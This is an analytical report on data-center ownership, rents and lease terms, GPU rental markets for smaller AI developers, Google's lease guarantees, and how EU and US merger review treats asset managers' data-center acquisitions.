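A tenant can turn down a data center lease more easily than it can move out later. Amazon plans to spend nearly $12 billion on equipment and building work in a group of Northern Virginia data centers that Blackstone owns with COPT Defense Properties, according to CommercialSearch's *Blackstone Lands $550M for Data Center Portfolio*. The buildings themselves are worth about $1 billion. A tenant that has spent twelve times the value of the building can hardly threaten to leave over the rent. This may be part of the reason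 more than 90 percent of hyperscale leases have been renewed in the past, a figure CoStar reports from the trust's filing.

Amazon's leases on the Virginia buildings have an average of about 4.2 years left, but Amazon has protected itself with the right to extend to 21.5. An extension right stops the landlord from replacing the tenant with one who will pay more. It protects against a rent increase only if the lease also fixes the later rent or ties it to a formula. If the rent resets to the market rate, the tenant pays any increase the shortage has caused, and a landlord with few competitors gains from it.

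A change of owner makes little difference to a tenant's rent in the middle of a lease, because the contract sets it. Blackstone's property fund BREIT oversees $25 billion of data-center projects, all leased in advance for 15 to 20 years, according to AltsWire's *BREIT's 2025 Data Center Development Up 81% Over Previous Year*. Common control of competing data centers can raise prices only when a tenant signs, renews or asks for something the lease doesn't cover, such as more power.

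### Tenants who can't

Smaller tenants pay more per kilowatt, and few of them could build their own data centers. The rents below are JLL's averages for the end of 2025, taken from Batson. Each yearly total applies the average rent to an example in that band.

| Size of lease | Rent per kW a month | Example | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 250 kW | $334, electricity included | 100 kW | $0.4 million |
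| 250 kW to 1 MW | $201 plus electricity | 500 kW | $1.2 million |
| 1 to 5 MW | $167 plus electricity | 2 MW | $4.0 million |
| 5 to 20 MW | $156 plus electricity | 10 MW | $18.7 million |
| Over 20 MW | $141 plus electricity | 100 MW | $169 million |

The 500-kilowatt tenant pays 43 percent more per kilowatt than the 100-megawatt one, but landlords do more work for small customers, so that gap alone isn't evidence of market power. Changes in rent over time are better evidence. In 2025, rents rose 13 percent on listings above 1 megawatt and 4 percent on those below. In the first half of 2026, CBRE's asking rents rose fastest for mid-sized leases, by 8.3 percent for 3 to 10 megawatts and 7.9 percent for 500 kilowatts to 3 megawatts, compared with 6.7 percent above 10 megawatts and 4.3 percent below 500 kilowatts. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* forecasts that average rents for leases of 250 to 500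 kilowatts will exceed $215.

If asset managers have gained any power over tenants, it should appear first among ordinary companies, such as banks, hospitals and manufacturers. These companies typically need between 500 kilowatts and 3 megawatts, and JLL says they are struggling to find that much capacity because they compete with hyperscale projects for space. Their alternatives are poor because, as Batson points out, cloud services cost significantly more than colocation, and building a data center takes a lot of money and staff. A landlord negotiates each lease separately, so it can charge a hospital more without offering Microsoft worse terms.

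Small tenants such as hospitals and large ones such as Microsoft mostly choose among different landlords. DataBank's US sites average about 7 megawatts, while Aligned's average 37. DigitalBridge controls both DataBank and Vantage, which builds very large campuses, but the two probably seldom bid for the same tenant. Their common control would then do tenants little harm, although it raises the national concentration index. CyrusOne and Aligned are more similar to each other than DataBank and Vantage are. An accurate test for smaller tenants would need a list, for each city, of the landlords within reach that offer small blocks of capacity, and existing rankings don't separate them out.

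Lease terms have also moved against tenants. According to CBRE, landlords of shared buildings are starting to charge tenants directly for taxes, insurance and upkeep. A growing number of US leases contain "take or pay" clauses, which charge the tenant for a minimum share of its reserved electricity, usually 60 to 85 percent, even if it uses less.

If a company reserves 10 megawatts, uses half, and must pay for at least 75 percent of what it reserved, it pays for 2.5 megawatts it never uses. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the commercial price in Virginia and several other states, that costs about $1.75 million a year, nearly a tenth of the rent. A landlord might impose such a clause because it has no competition, or it may only be passing on its own obligation, since electricity companies have been demanding larger deposits and minimum payments from data centers, as Batson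 reported in mid-2025. A tenant can find out by asking to see the landlord's contract with the utility.

### When the tenant picks the landlord

On November 16, 2026, the Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust announced its first purchase, a 75.1 percent stake in two joint ventures with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The ventures will own 13 new powered shells with 647 megawatts of capacity, and the deal values the portfolio at about $5 billion. AWS keeps the other 24.9 percent and leases back all 13 buildings (Dina 2026, *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres*). The trust expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year.

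This is a sale-leaseback, in which the former owner stays on as tenant. The triple-net lease runs for 12 years, with two ten-year renewals and rent that rises 2.75 percent a year, according to secwatch.observer's *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (2026), an automated summary of the trust's filing. First-year net income is 7 percent of the price, or about $350 million, according to 金融界's *数据中心出表、永久资本入场 黑石与亚马逊50亿美元售后回租局* (2026).

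That is about $45 per kilowatt a month, compared with JLL's average of $141 for large leases. The comparison doesn't show whether Amazon got a bargain, because Amazon is renting little more than the building and its power connection. It installs the cooling and electrical equipment itself, and those systems make up most of the cost of a finished data center.

Over 12 years the rent adds up to about $4.9 billion, slightly less than the value of the buildings, and Amazon gets about a quarter of it back through its stake. The investors will have earned about 8 percent a year before interest and fees if the buildings are still worth $5 billion in 2038, and will have lost a little if they are worth nothing. According to *BXDC's $5 Billion AWS Deal Runs on $1.9 Billion of Cash* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the buildings' later value depends on the power contracts. Amazon has passed most of the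 risk that the buildings lose value to the trust's shareholders and lenders.

The price wasn't especially favorable to Amazon. The 7 percent yield is at the top of the 5.75 to 7 percent range the trust had said it wanted, and a higher yield means the buyer pays less for the same rent. Digital Realty expects a yield of just over 6.5 percent on the Virginia buildings it is buying from Blackstone, according to Latham & Watkins. But a building in Mississippi or northern Indiana should normally sell for less than one in Virginia, the busiest market in the world.

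Amazon had bargaining power because it owned the buildings. It could have kept them, sold them to another investor or borrowed against them, and it needed only money from Blackstone. An ordinary tenant needs data center space that its landlord controls. Because Amazon already owned the buildings, the deal takes no supplier away from other tenants, although it adds 647 megawatts to the buildings Blackstone manages. Counting the 647 megawatts as running would raise Blackstone's share of the 17 large landlords' capacity from 11 to 18 percent, and that increase alone would wrongly suggest that tenants had lost bargaining power.

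Amazon could lose some of its advantage in 2038. It can stay until 2058 at a predictable cost if renewal rents follow the same 2.75 percent formula, but if they reset to market levels, it will be negotiating with a landlord that controls buildings full of Amazon's equipment. Its 24.9 percent stake will help, since about a quarter of any rent increase would come back to it, and the joint venture terms may give it a veto over some decisions.

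The deal may also change the record of who owns the largest AI sites. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, in northern Indiana, had no known outside landlord. The trust didn't name the campuses in the deal in its announcement, so it's unclear whether New Carlisle is among them. More such sales are likely either way, because the trust says buying from hyperscalers doubles the market it can invest in.

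### If demand falls

Demand from hyperscalers weakened briefly in early 2025, when some of them walked away from leases. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two private landlords. They later reported that it had abandoned considerably more, some of which Google and Meta took over. Batson found that annual rent growth in JLL's data had slowed to 3 percent by mid-2025, but he couldn't yet tell whether the trend had broken. By December it was 9 percent, although JLL had widened its coverage in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

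Ownership hardly changed in those months, but rent growth slowed when large tenants hesitated and sped up when they came back. This is more evidence that demand has been driving rents, and it shows that landlords' leverage can weaken within a few months.

Nothing similar was visible by late 2026. Global vacancy was still falling in November (Cawley, 2026, *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*), and JLL expects vacancy in North America to stay near zero through 2028. But 66 gigawatts of capacity are under construction in North America alone, and if AI companies need less than expected, much of that space will be finished after the demand for it has gone.

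Tenants with long leases would get no relief. Amazon's rent on the 13 buildings would still rise by 2.75 percent a year, to about $472 million in year 12, even if new tenants nearby were paying half as much. The gains would go to companies signing new leases and those whose leases were about to end.

Common control could matter much more in a slump than it does now. An owner with a finished, empty building will accept almost any rent that covers its running costs, because the construction money is already spent. Suppose A and B each have 100 megawatts standing empty, and A would accept $50 per kilowatt a month and B would accept $55. C has built nothing and still needs $140, and the tenant can build its own data center for $130. With separate owners, A wins the lease at about $55. A common owner of A and B could charge almost $130. That is about $75 more per kilowatt a month, or $90 million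 a year, compared with $6 million in the original example with self-build.

During a shortage, by contrast, B is often full and can't undercut A, no matter who owns B. Current rents could therefore show little sign of market power even if common ownership would later keep them from falling as far as they should. If a regulator waited for a slump to find out, the platforms would already have shared an owner for years.

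Hyperscalers would probably limit the damage by becoming landlords. A company paying for space it doesn't need will sublet it, if its lease allows, at any price above the extra cost of hosting a subtenant. AI companies already lease capacity from hyperscalers, according to Steele. If Microsoft offered 100 spare megawatts at $60, the common owner of A and B could charge no more than that, and the cost of common control would fall back from $90 million to $6 million a year.

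## Testing whether smaller AI developers are shut out of compute

Few small AI developers negotiate with a data-center landlord. A startup that wants 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, needs about 96 kilowatts of power and rents chips that a cloud company has already installed. It pays by the chip-hour, which is one chip used for one hour. If the cloud company is a neocloud, it often leases the data hall from a landlord, which an asset manager may own.

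That lease can affect the startup even though the startup never sees it. A higher rent could raise the price the neocloud charges the startup per chip-hour. The landlord could turn the neocloud away and sign Microsoft instead. Or the landlord's owner could hold a stake in a rival cloud or AI developer and keep the neocloud out to help that investment.

### Who rents chips, and for how long

The length of the contract largely decides who gets chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). (GPU is the usual name for this kind of chip.)

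| Contract | Typical customers | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | Anyone, including startups | Leftover capacity at a posted price that rarely changes |
| 3 months to about 3 years | Smaller AI labs and startups | Privately negotiated |
| 4 to 5 years | Large AI labs | 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, with a say in the design |

Large labs also compete for the shorter contracts. They have been renewing their contracts for old H100 clusters, so those chips don't come back on the market. Smaller labs have responded by signing for more than four years and paying over 20 percent in advance. A startup that reserves 512 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips for three years at $5.02 per chip per hour commits to $67.5 million, and would pay $13.5 million upfront with a 20 percent advance. Many startups can't raise that much before they have a product.

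When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or similar chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none. The firm helps AI labs find chips and sells research on the market, so it has some interest in describing a shortage, but other evidence also points to one. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found in November that cloud companies marked only 30 percent of their H100 listings and 10 percent of their B300 listings as available. Those percentages understate supply because they count listings with unknown stock as unavailable.

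Small developers are therefore having trouble getting chips. It is harder to tell whether the data centers' owners contribute to the problem.

### How much of a chip-hour is rent

A month has about 730 hours, so the rent per chip-hour is the monthly rent per kilowatt times the kilowatts each chip needs, divided by 730.

Large data center leases now rent for about $150 per kilowatt per month, estimated by raising JLL's $141 average by 6.7 percent, the increase in CBRE's asking rents for large blocks in the first half of 2026. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and network, so its rent is about $0.31 an hour ($150 × 1.5 ÷ 730 hours in a month). Newer chips need more power. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 chips of the B300's generation, or 2.1 kilowatts each, which puts their rent at about $0.43 an hour. Electricity is extra. At 8 cents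 per kilowatt-hour, it adds about 12 cents an hour for an H100, before cooling.

A recent lease can be used to check the $150 figure. Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to rent about 401 megawatts for 20 years from TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, for about $19 billion, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). That averages $197 per kilowatt a month. If the rent rises 3 percent a year, as it does in many new leases, it starts at about $147.

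| Chip and contract | Price per chip-hour | Rent per chip-hour | Rent as share of price | Price rise if rent goes up 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one year (March 2026) | $2.35 | $0.31 | 13% | 2.6% |
| H100, reserved (November) | $3.26 | $0.31 | 9% | 1.9% |
| H100, on demand (November) | $3.92 | $0.31 | 8% | 1.6% |
| B300, reserved (November) | $5.02 | $0.43 | 9% | 1.7% |
| B300, on demand (November) | $9.32 | $0.43 | 5% | 0.9% |

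The March price comes from SemiAnalysis. The others are Sarı's medians of posted prices, which leave out privately negotiated deals. The last column assumes the cloud company passes on the whole increase.

The startup with 64 H100s would pay $1.83 million for a year at the reserved price. A 20 percent rent increase would add about $35,000. In the earlier auction example, a common owner of the two best sites could add $15 per kilowatt, which comes to 3 cents per H100-hour.

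A small neocloud pays more than $150 per kilowatt per month. If it leases half a megawatt at $215, CBRE's forecast for leases of that size, rent comes to 44 cents per H100-hour, and a 20 percent rise in rent adds 2.7 percent to the reserved price. Recent changes in chip rental prices have been much larger. The one-year H100 price rose from $1.70 to $2.35 between October 2025 and March 2026, an increase of 65 cents, which is more than the entire 44-cent rent. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100's hourly price on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September. The neocloud Nebius then raised its on-demand B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50 from October 1, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. No plausible change in building rent could have caused increases of that size.

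The building makes up a much larger share of what a rack of AI chips costs than of what it rents for. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), three Bank of Italy economists, estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a rack of 72 chips costs about $4.5 million, including land, building and cooling. The server rack itself is about two thirds of that. Major clouds quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent rack, or $10 to $16 per chip-hour, and running it costs about $0.2 million a year. On those figures, a fully rented rack pays for itself in around a year. Large customers pay less than the quoted prices, but the cloud company's price clearly leaves far more room for profit than the landlord's.

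A cloud company with that kind of margin and no spare chips already charges what customers will pay, so a rent rise would at first come out of its profit. Over several years, higher rent could discourage neoclouds from opening new data halls, which would hurt startups more than the direct cost. Rent would also matter more if hourly chip prices collapsed, because the same 31 cents would be nearly a third of the price of an H100 at $1 an hour.

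### Why landlords prefer strong tenants

Landlords could harm smaller AI developers more by their choice of tenants than by the rent they charge, because a neocloud that can't get data center space can't offer chips to anyone. CBRE (2026) reports that some landlords will lease large amounts of space to tenants without investment-grade credit, while others serve only the world's largest technology companies.

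Landlords worry about neoclouds partly because a neocloud typically commits to a building for 10 to 15 years, while its smaller customers sign for one to three. If demand fell, the neocloud would lose customers but still owe rent, whereas Microsoft would keep paying from the rest of its business. If the neocloud defaulted, the landlord would have to find a new tenant when the same fall in demand had hit every other neocloud.

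According to Steele, construction loans cost 2 to 3 percentage points more when the tenant has weak credit, and lenders judge such projects case by case. CBRE estimates that the most demanding buildings cost $14 million to $16 million per megawatt. If a data center developer borrows 70 percent of $15 million, the extra interest comes to $210,000 to $315,000 per megawatt a year, or $17.50 to $26 per kilowatt a month. A neocloud would therefore pay more for its weak credit than it would lose to the common owner in the auction example. That is still only about 4 to 5 cents per H100-hour, so outright refusal is the greater danger to a small AI developer.

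Some smaller tenants do get capacity. According to Steele, neoclouds account for 11 percent of this year's North American demand and specialist AI companies for another 7 percent. If those shares apply to the 25 gigawatts that tenants and owner-occupiers took up in the first half of 2026, neoclouds got about 2.75 gigawatts, enough for 1.3 million chips at 2.1 kilowatts each. Some of that capacity won't reach small AI developers, because neoclouds also supply hyperscalers. CBRE reported that in the second half of 2025 lenders provided more than $8 billion for projects that data center developers were building to CoreWeave's specification. It added that neoclouds need closer credit checks than the investment-grade tenants the industry was used to.

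Concentrated ownership isn't obviously the cause of this screening. An independent data center developer that borrows from the same banks faces the same extra interest, and a fund looking for higher returns might accept a weaker tenant more readily than a cautious family firm would. But ownership may matter more after construction. If listed trusts like Blackstone's, which wants hyperscaler tenants, become the main buyers of finished data centers, developers who plan to sell to them will have another reason to prefer Microsoft to a neocloud.

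Startups could still rent chips in that case, but more of them would have to rent from hyperscalers, as some AI companies already do. They could pay much more. In early November, listed on-demand prices for the H200, a slightly newer chip than the H100, ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft, although the services differ and Beam's chips may not have been in stock.

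### Borrowing Google's credit

A financially weak tenant can lease a data hall if a stronger company guarantees the rent. Google has become the main provider of these guarantees. Its parent, Alphabet (2026), reported that its exposure to them rose from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $43.8 billion in June 2026. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that exposure reached $48.0 billion by the end of September, with another $27.7 billion promised.

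Many of the deals involve Fluidstack, a cloud startup that Google backs and that raised $830 million in July at a valuation of $7.5 billion, according to ServerNews' *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд* (2026). They typically work like this:

1. A developer with land and a power connection, often a former cryptocurrency miner such as TeraWulf or Hut 8, plans a data center.
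2. Fluidstack leases it, installs Google's own AI chips (called TPUs) and rents the computing to Anthropic.
3. Google promises to cover the rent if the tenant defaults.
4. The developer borrows to build, and its lenders rely on Google's credit instead of Fluidstack's.

This account comes from 张's *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单*, which draws on reporting by The Information. By July, Google's guarantees covered about ten projects with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity. A separate arrangement finances the chips, and Broadcom, which helps design them, guarantees many of those loans.

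In other deals, such as the one with TeraWulf, Anthropic signs the lease itself. Google agreed in early November to support the debt for the TeraWulf project. In July, a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley was reportedly preparing to lend $15 billion to Nexus Data Centers, a private developer in Texas, with Google guaranteeing Anthropic's lease payments, according to MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026). If the guarantee removed the full 2 to 3 percentage point penalty for weak credit, Nexus would save $300 million to $450 million a year in interest on a loan of that size.

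Google gains customers for its chips, which compete with Nvidia's. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes the guarantees as a sales method, and The Information's sources said Google expects the chip revenue to be far larger than the obligations. Google also receives warrants, which let it buy shares in the developers at a set price. If a tenant defaults, Google can take over the lease for its own use or sublet the space. That right is valuable during a shortage because Google would get a finished hall with power while other companies wait years. In June, Alphabet valued its liability under the guarantees at $815 million, about 2 percent of the maximum it could owe.

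According to SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers also sometimes help by signing the contract with the neocloud themselves and reselling the computing to an AI lab, keeping part of the revenue. The neocloud's lenders then see a hyperscaler as the customer.

Anthropic, the known beneficiary of Google's guarantees, is one of the largest AI developers. Google doesn't have the same reason to guarantee a building for a startup with 64 chips. The startup might benefit indirectly if Anthropic's move into the guaranteed buildings frees up space elsewhere, but Anthropic could also fill the new buildings and keep its old chips. The guarantees give landlords less say over who gets a building and Google more, and Google sells chips and cloud services and develops its own AI models. They also bring in landlords such as TeraWulf and Nexus, which none of the five big asset managers is known to control.

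### Owners with AI interests of their own

Competition lawyers call it foreclosure when a company controls something its rivals need and refuses to supply it, or supplies it on worse terms. In data centers, the concern is that a landlord could do this to tenants that compete with AI developers or cloud providers its owner has invested in. Several owners have such investments, though their size varies widely.

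| Owner | Data centers | Interests in AI developers, clouds or chips |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock (GIP) | Aligned; CyrusOne with KKR | Partnership with Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI and MGX; funds invested in Anthropic |
| MGX | Aligned, as co-owner | Stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic; founding investor in Stargate |
| Blackstone | QTS, AirTrunk | Crux AI, a cloud venture with Alphabet; funds invested in Anthropic; lender to CoreWeave |
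| SoftBank | DigitalBridge's platforms | About 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025; Stargate; a planned neocloud |
| Brookfield | Compass, Centersquare and others | Radiant, a cloud company that rents out AI chips |
| KKR | CyrusOne with BlackRock | Helix, with Nvidia as a partner |

Crux AI is the most direct case of a data center landlord also owning part of a cloud company. Crux plans to offer computing on Google's chips, and Alphabet holds only a minority stake. Alphabet has promised but not yet signed $27.7 billion in guarantees, and according to Sean, $10 billion of that is for Crux. Blackstone could own both the building, through QTS, and a large part of the cloud company inside it, while Alphabet guaranteed the rent. Other neoclouds that want space from QTS would then be seeking it from a company whose owner also has a large stake in one of their competitors.

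Microsoft and xAI have both invested in the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which helped buy Aligned in July. xAI competes with small developers, and Microsoft's cloud competes with the neoclouds that supply them. It isn't known whether either investor has a say in which tenants Aligned accepts. The large managers also have holdings in Anthropic, but these are small shares of a very large company and give them little reason to turn a tenant away.

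SoftBank, now DigitalBridge's parent, has the most at stake. OpenAI is central to its plans. SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle are behind Stargate, a building program that had grown to nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity by the end of 2025, according to CBRE.

### When favoritism would pay

Suppose an owner has an empty 10-megawatt hall and 51 percent of a cloud company. A rival neocloud offers to rent the hall for $150 per kilowatt a month, or $18 million a year. It plans to install 4,800 B300 chips, which would bring in $211 million a year in revenue at the reserved price if customers used them all the time. If a fifth of that is profit, the business would make $42 million a year.

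If the owner refuses to lease to the neocloud and the hall stands empty for three months, the owner loses $4.5 million in rent. It gains only from customers who move to its own cloud instead of using the neocloud. Each 10 percent of the neocloud's business that moves is worth about $2.2 million to the owner in the first year, so at least 21 percent has to move for the owner to gain from refusing. A new cloud company with a small market share is unlikely to attract that much, since the neocloud can lease from another landlord and its customers can go to other clouds.

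A smaller stake makes refusal even less attractive. With 11 percent, the size of SoftBank's holding in OpenAI, about 97 percent of the business would have to move for refusal to break even. That calculation assumes that the firm making the decision bears all the lost rent, but in DigitalBridge's funds, outside investors would bear most of it. If SoftBank lost only a fifth of the rent, through its share of the funds' profits, the break-even point would fall to 19 percent. The manager's legal duty to its clients therefore matters more for small developers than the size of SoftBank's stake does.

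During a shortage, an owner loses almost nothing by refusing a neocloud, because a hyperscaler will take the hall immediately. But if the owner's own cloud has sold out its chips, it can't take on the refused customers. It could then gain only from higher prices, and 4,800 chips are far too few to raise them.

An owner is more likely to favor its own cloud by offering it the next data hall with power, without inviting other bids. No hall would stand empty, and startups could still rent the chips from the owner's cloud. Startups would be worse off if this happened often enough to leave fewer independent neoclouds, or if the owner's cloud reserved its chips for a few large customers.

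Landlords could also misuse information. A neocloud that wants to expand has to tell its landlord how much power it needs and when, which reveals much of its plans to the landlord's own cloud business. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission raised a similar concern about the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic). The staff wrote that such deals could give the cloud company sensitive information, make it harder for developers to switch clouds, and affect other developers' access to computing. Their report didn't cover data-center landlords.

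Evidence of landlord favoritism would be hard to find because failed lease negotiations leave no public record. A neocloud that loses a data hall to Microsoft can't tell whether the landlord preferred Microsoft's credit or was helping a partner. A regulator could compare the bids, and the most suspicious pattern would be a landlord rejecting a higher bid, backed by an equally strong guarantee, in favor of a company its owner had invested in.

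### What runs short first

Asset managers also finance much of the capacity that small developers rent. In May 2024, Blackstone led a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, which used the money to buy chips. DigitalBridge's credit arm and BlackRock were among the other lenders. Two new sellers of computing, Crux and Radiant, should help startups unless they drive out existing sellers.

More money helps only if chips and power are available to buy. SemiAnalysis describes shortages of advanced chip manufacturing and memory. Early in 2026, AI server makers raised prices by much more than their costs had risen, and some neoclouds delayed or abandoned projects as a result. Hardware was the obstacle in those cases, but in others it is power. CBRE reports that grid capacity for existing projects is largely booked through 2030 in most markets. The two shortages are hard to separate because a chip can earn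 money only once it has both data center space and electricity.

Timing is a better guide to whether data center deals caused the shortage. The H100's price began to climb in late 2025, before Aligned was sold, SoftBank bought DigitalBridge, or Blackstone's venture with Google could have opened a data hall. Those deals therefore can't have caused the shortage, though they could prolong it or change who gets through it.

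The cloud market is also more concentrated than the landlords' market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 65 percent of the world's cloud business, according to figures Carpinelli and colleagues cite. That share adds at least 1,408 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the minimum if the three are equal in size, while the 17 big US landlords add up to 1,088 at most. The comparison is loose because the cloud figure is worldwide and covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI chips, and hyperscalers' clouds compete with many neoclouds for AI work. But a startup choosing where to rent chips is more likely to face a dominant seller among clouds than among landlords.

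Competition authorities have also looked mainly at cloud services. In July 2025 an inquiry for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in this market was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. The inquiry cited Microsoft's software licensing and obstacles to switching providers, and it recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

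Some developers can get computing time through public programs instead of the commercial market. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot since January 2024 that gives researchers computing time, much of it donated by companies. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. That is enough for 85 projects of 64 chips each, but less than a quarter of what one large AI lab might rent in a single 50-megawatt deal. By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which give startups and researchers access to public supercomputers.

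By subsidizing time on chips that private companies run, India's government has been able to offer more than 30,000 of them, far more than Britain has in its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. But those companies still need data center space and power, so the Indian program would be exposed if landlords began to favor their own clouds. Isambard-AI avoids that risk because it is on a university's site.

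## Judging an acquisition under merger law

A competition authority seldom sees the bids for a lease, but it usually learns of a large purchase in advance because the buyer has to report the deal and wait before completing it. The authority can block the deal or demand changes. For a data-center purchase, officials first establish whether the buyer has to report it and which of the buyer's other companies to include in the review. They then check whether any of those companies compete with the target in the same city, sell to it or buy from it. If they find a problem, they decide what the buyer must give up. Authorities have usually cleared asset managers' purchases quickly, because most of these deals replace one owner with another and leave the number of competing landlords unchanged.

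### Which deals buyers have to report

The European Commission reviews a deal if the companies involved have combined worldwide sales of more than €5 billion and at least two of them each have sales of more than €250 million in the EU. The buyers' sales count as well as the target's. NGD, the Welsh data center in the decision that applied the 50-kilometer rule, had yearly sales of only €33.45 million, according to the Commission. The Commission reviewed its purchase in 2020 because both buyers, Colony Capital and PSP, exceeded the €250 million threshold. If Colony Capital had bought NGD alone, only one company would have exceeded it, and any review would have fallen to national authorities.

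Joint purchases by large funds therefore reach the Commission even when they have little to do with Europe. It has twice approved new controlling owners for Prime Data Centers, an American company. IEU Monitoring reported the first approval in March 2025, for Ares, Macquarie and Data Realty. Snowhawk LP joined them in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears data centre merger, citing limited impact on competition* (2026). Both times, the Commission's stated reason was that the deal would have a limited impact on Europe.

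In the US, whether a buyer must report a deal depends mainly on its price. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, buyers generally have to report deals worth more than $133.9 million if the companies are large enough, and deals above $535.5 million whatever the companies' size, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. At $15 million per megawatt, $133.9 million buys about 9 megawatts of new data center, and DataBank's American sites average about 7. A manager could buy sites of that size one at a time from different sellers without filing. Splitting a purchase from one seller is harder, because assets bought from the same seller within 180 days count together.

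### Which of the buyer's companies count

The European Commission counts the companies that a buyer controls, alone or jointly. In the NGD case, Colony Capital was to hold about 45.9 percent of the equity, PSP 23 percent, NGD's managers 8.2 percent and a group of minority investors 23 percent. PSP could veto the budget, the business plan and the choice of chief executive, so the Commission treated it as a controlling owner. The minority investors together had the same share as PSP but no control.

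The Commission then listed the data-center businesses that the two buyers already controlled. Colony Capital had Zayo, with seven data centers in Europe, and Aptum, with one in Portsmouth. It also shared control of Etix with PSP, and Etix had 11 sites in Europe but none in Britain.

These lists can help anyone tracing ownership. The European Commission's *Case M.11292* (2023) names DigitalBridge, AustralianSuper and PSP as the buyers sharing control of Vantage's European business. Silver Lake, an American technology investor, replaced PSP five months later, according to *Case M.11465* (2024). Between those two decisions, the Commission addressed its decision on Vantage's North American assets, *Case M.11434* (2024), to both Silver Lake and DigitalBridge. DigitalBridge therefore cannot run Vantage alone in Europe, and probably not in North America either. This weakens the case for adding all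 of Vantage's 314 American megawatts to DigitalBridge's total when calculating the HHI.

The US reporting rules set a higher threshold for control. In a partnership or limited liability company, control means a right to at least half of the profits, or of the assets if the business closes. According to Chambers, buying a smaller interest doesn't require a filing. An investor could therefore buy a 23 percent stake like PSP's in an American partnership without filing, even if the stake came with vetoes. Funds often use partnerships, and the vehicle that bought NGD was a partnership.

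### When the buyer has nothing nearby

The NGD purchase removed no competitor around Newport. The buyers said that hyperscalers may care less about distance, but that the combined share would be below 10 percent even in a UK-wide market. The Commission consulted market participants, and none objected.

NGD had 70 to 80 percent of the colocation market around Newport, a share that would normally worry officials. The Commission gave this little weight because a single hyperscale customer accounted for most of the share. That customer said it had plenty of alternatives and already had contracts with other providers.

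This reasoning applies better to the hyperscaler than to NGD's smaller customers. Suppose NGD had 75 percent of the local market and the hyperscaler took 75 percent of NGD's capacity. NGD would still have about 43 percent of the market excluding the hyperscaler (18.75 of 43.75 points), assuming its local rivals had no hyperscale customers. But NGD had that position before the sale, and merger review covers only what a deal changes.

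If a deal creates little or no overlap, the Commission can use a simplified procedure, which ends in a short decision without a market analysis. The European Commission's *Case M.10569* (2022) cleared KKR and GIP's purchase of CyrusOne this way, 23 days after they notified the deal. The decision describes GIP as a fund manager that invests mainly in transport, energy, waste and water. It names no city and does not mention Global Technical Realty, the European landlord that KKR had founded in 2020. That company may have had nothing running near CyrusOne's sites, but readers cannot check this from the published text.

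Later fund purchases followed the same route, including BlackRock's move into Frankfurt (EU Reporter, *Commission clears acquisition of Mainova WebHouse by Mainova and BlackRock*) and the purchase of a French company (The Brussels Times, *EU clears transatlantic takeover of key data centre firm without concerns*, 2026).

| Target | Who gained joint control | Reason the Commission published |
|---|---|---|
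| CyrusOne (2022) | KKR and GIP | None beyond the rules of the simplified procedure |
| Vantage's European business (2024) | Silver Lake, joining two existing owners | None beyond the rules of the simplified procedure |
| Mainova WebHouse, Frankfurt (2024) | BlackRock, joining the utility Mainova | Limited market positions |
| Yondr | CDPQ and DigitalBridge | Companies not active in the same or vertically related markets |
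| Eclairion, France (2026) | Two French investors and the American firm Davidson Kempner | Limited combined market position |

The Commission's reason in the Yondr case is puzzling, because DigitalBridge already shared control of Vantage's data centers across Europe and the UK. The Commission may have compared the two companies city by city and found no city where both operate, or it may have decided that Yondr's unfinished sites didn't compete yet. The notice that EU Reporter published doesn't include an explanation.

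A fund that buys its first platform in a city does not raise the HHI there, whether the target has 5 percent of the city's market or 75 percent.

### When one landlord buys another

Landlords that buy their rivals have faced longer reviews. When Equinix bid £2.3 billion for Telecity in 2015, the Commission found that the two companies "frequently compete against each other for customer contracts" in Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt, PYMNTS reported. It approved the purchase only after Equinix agreed to sell eight data centers.

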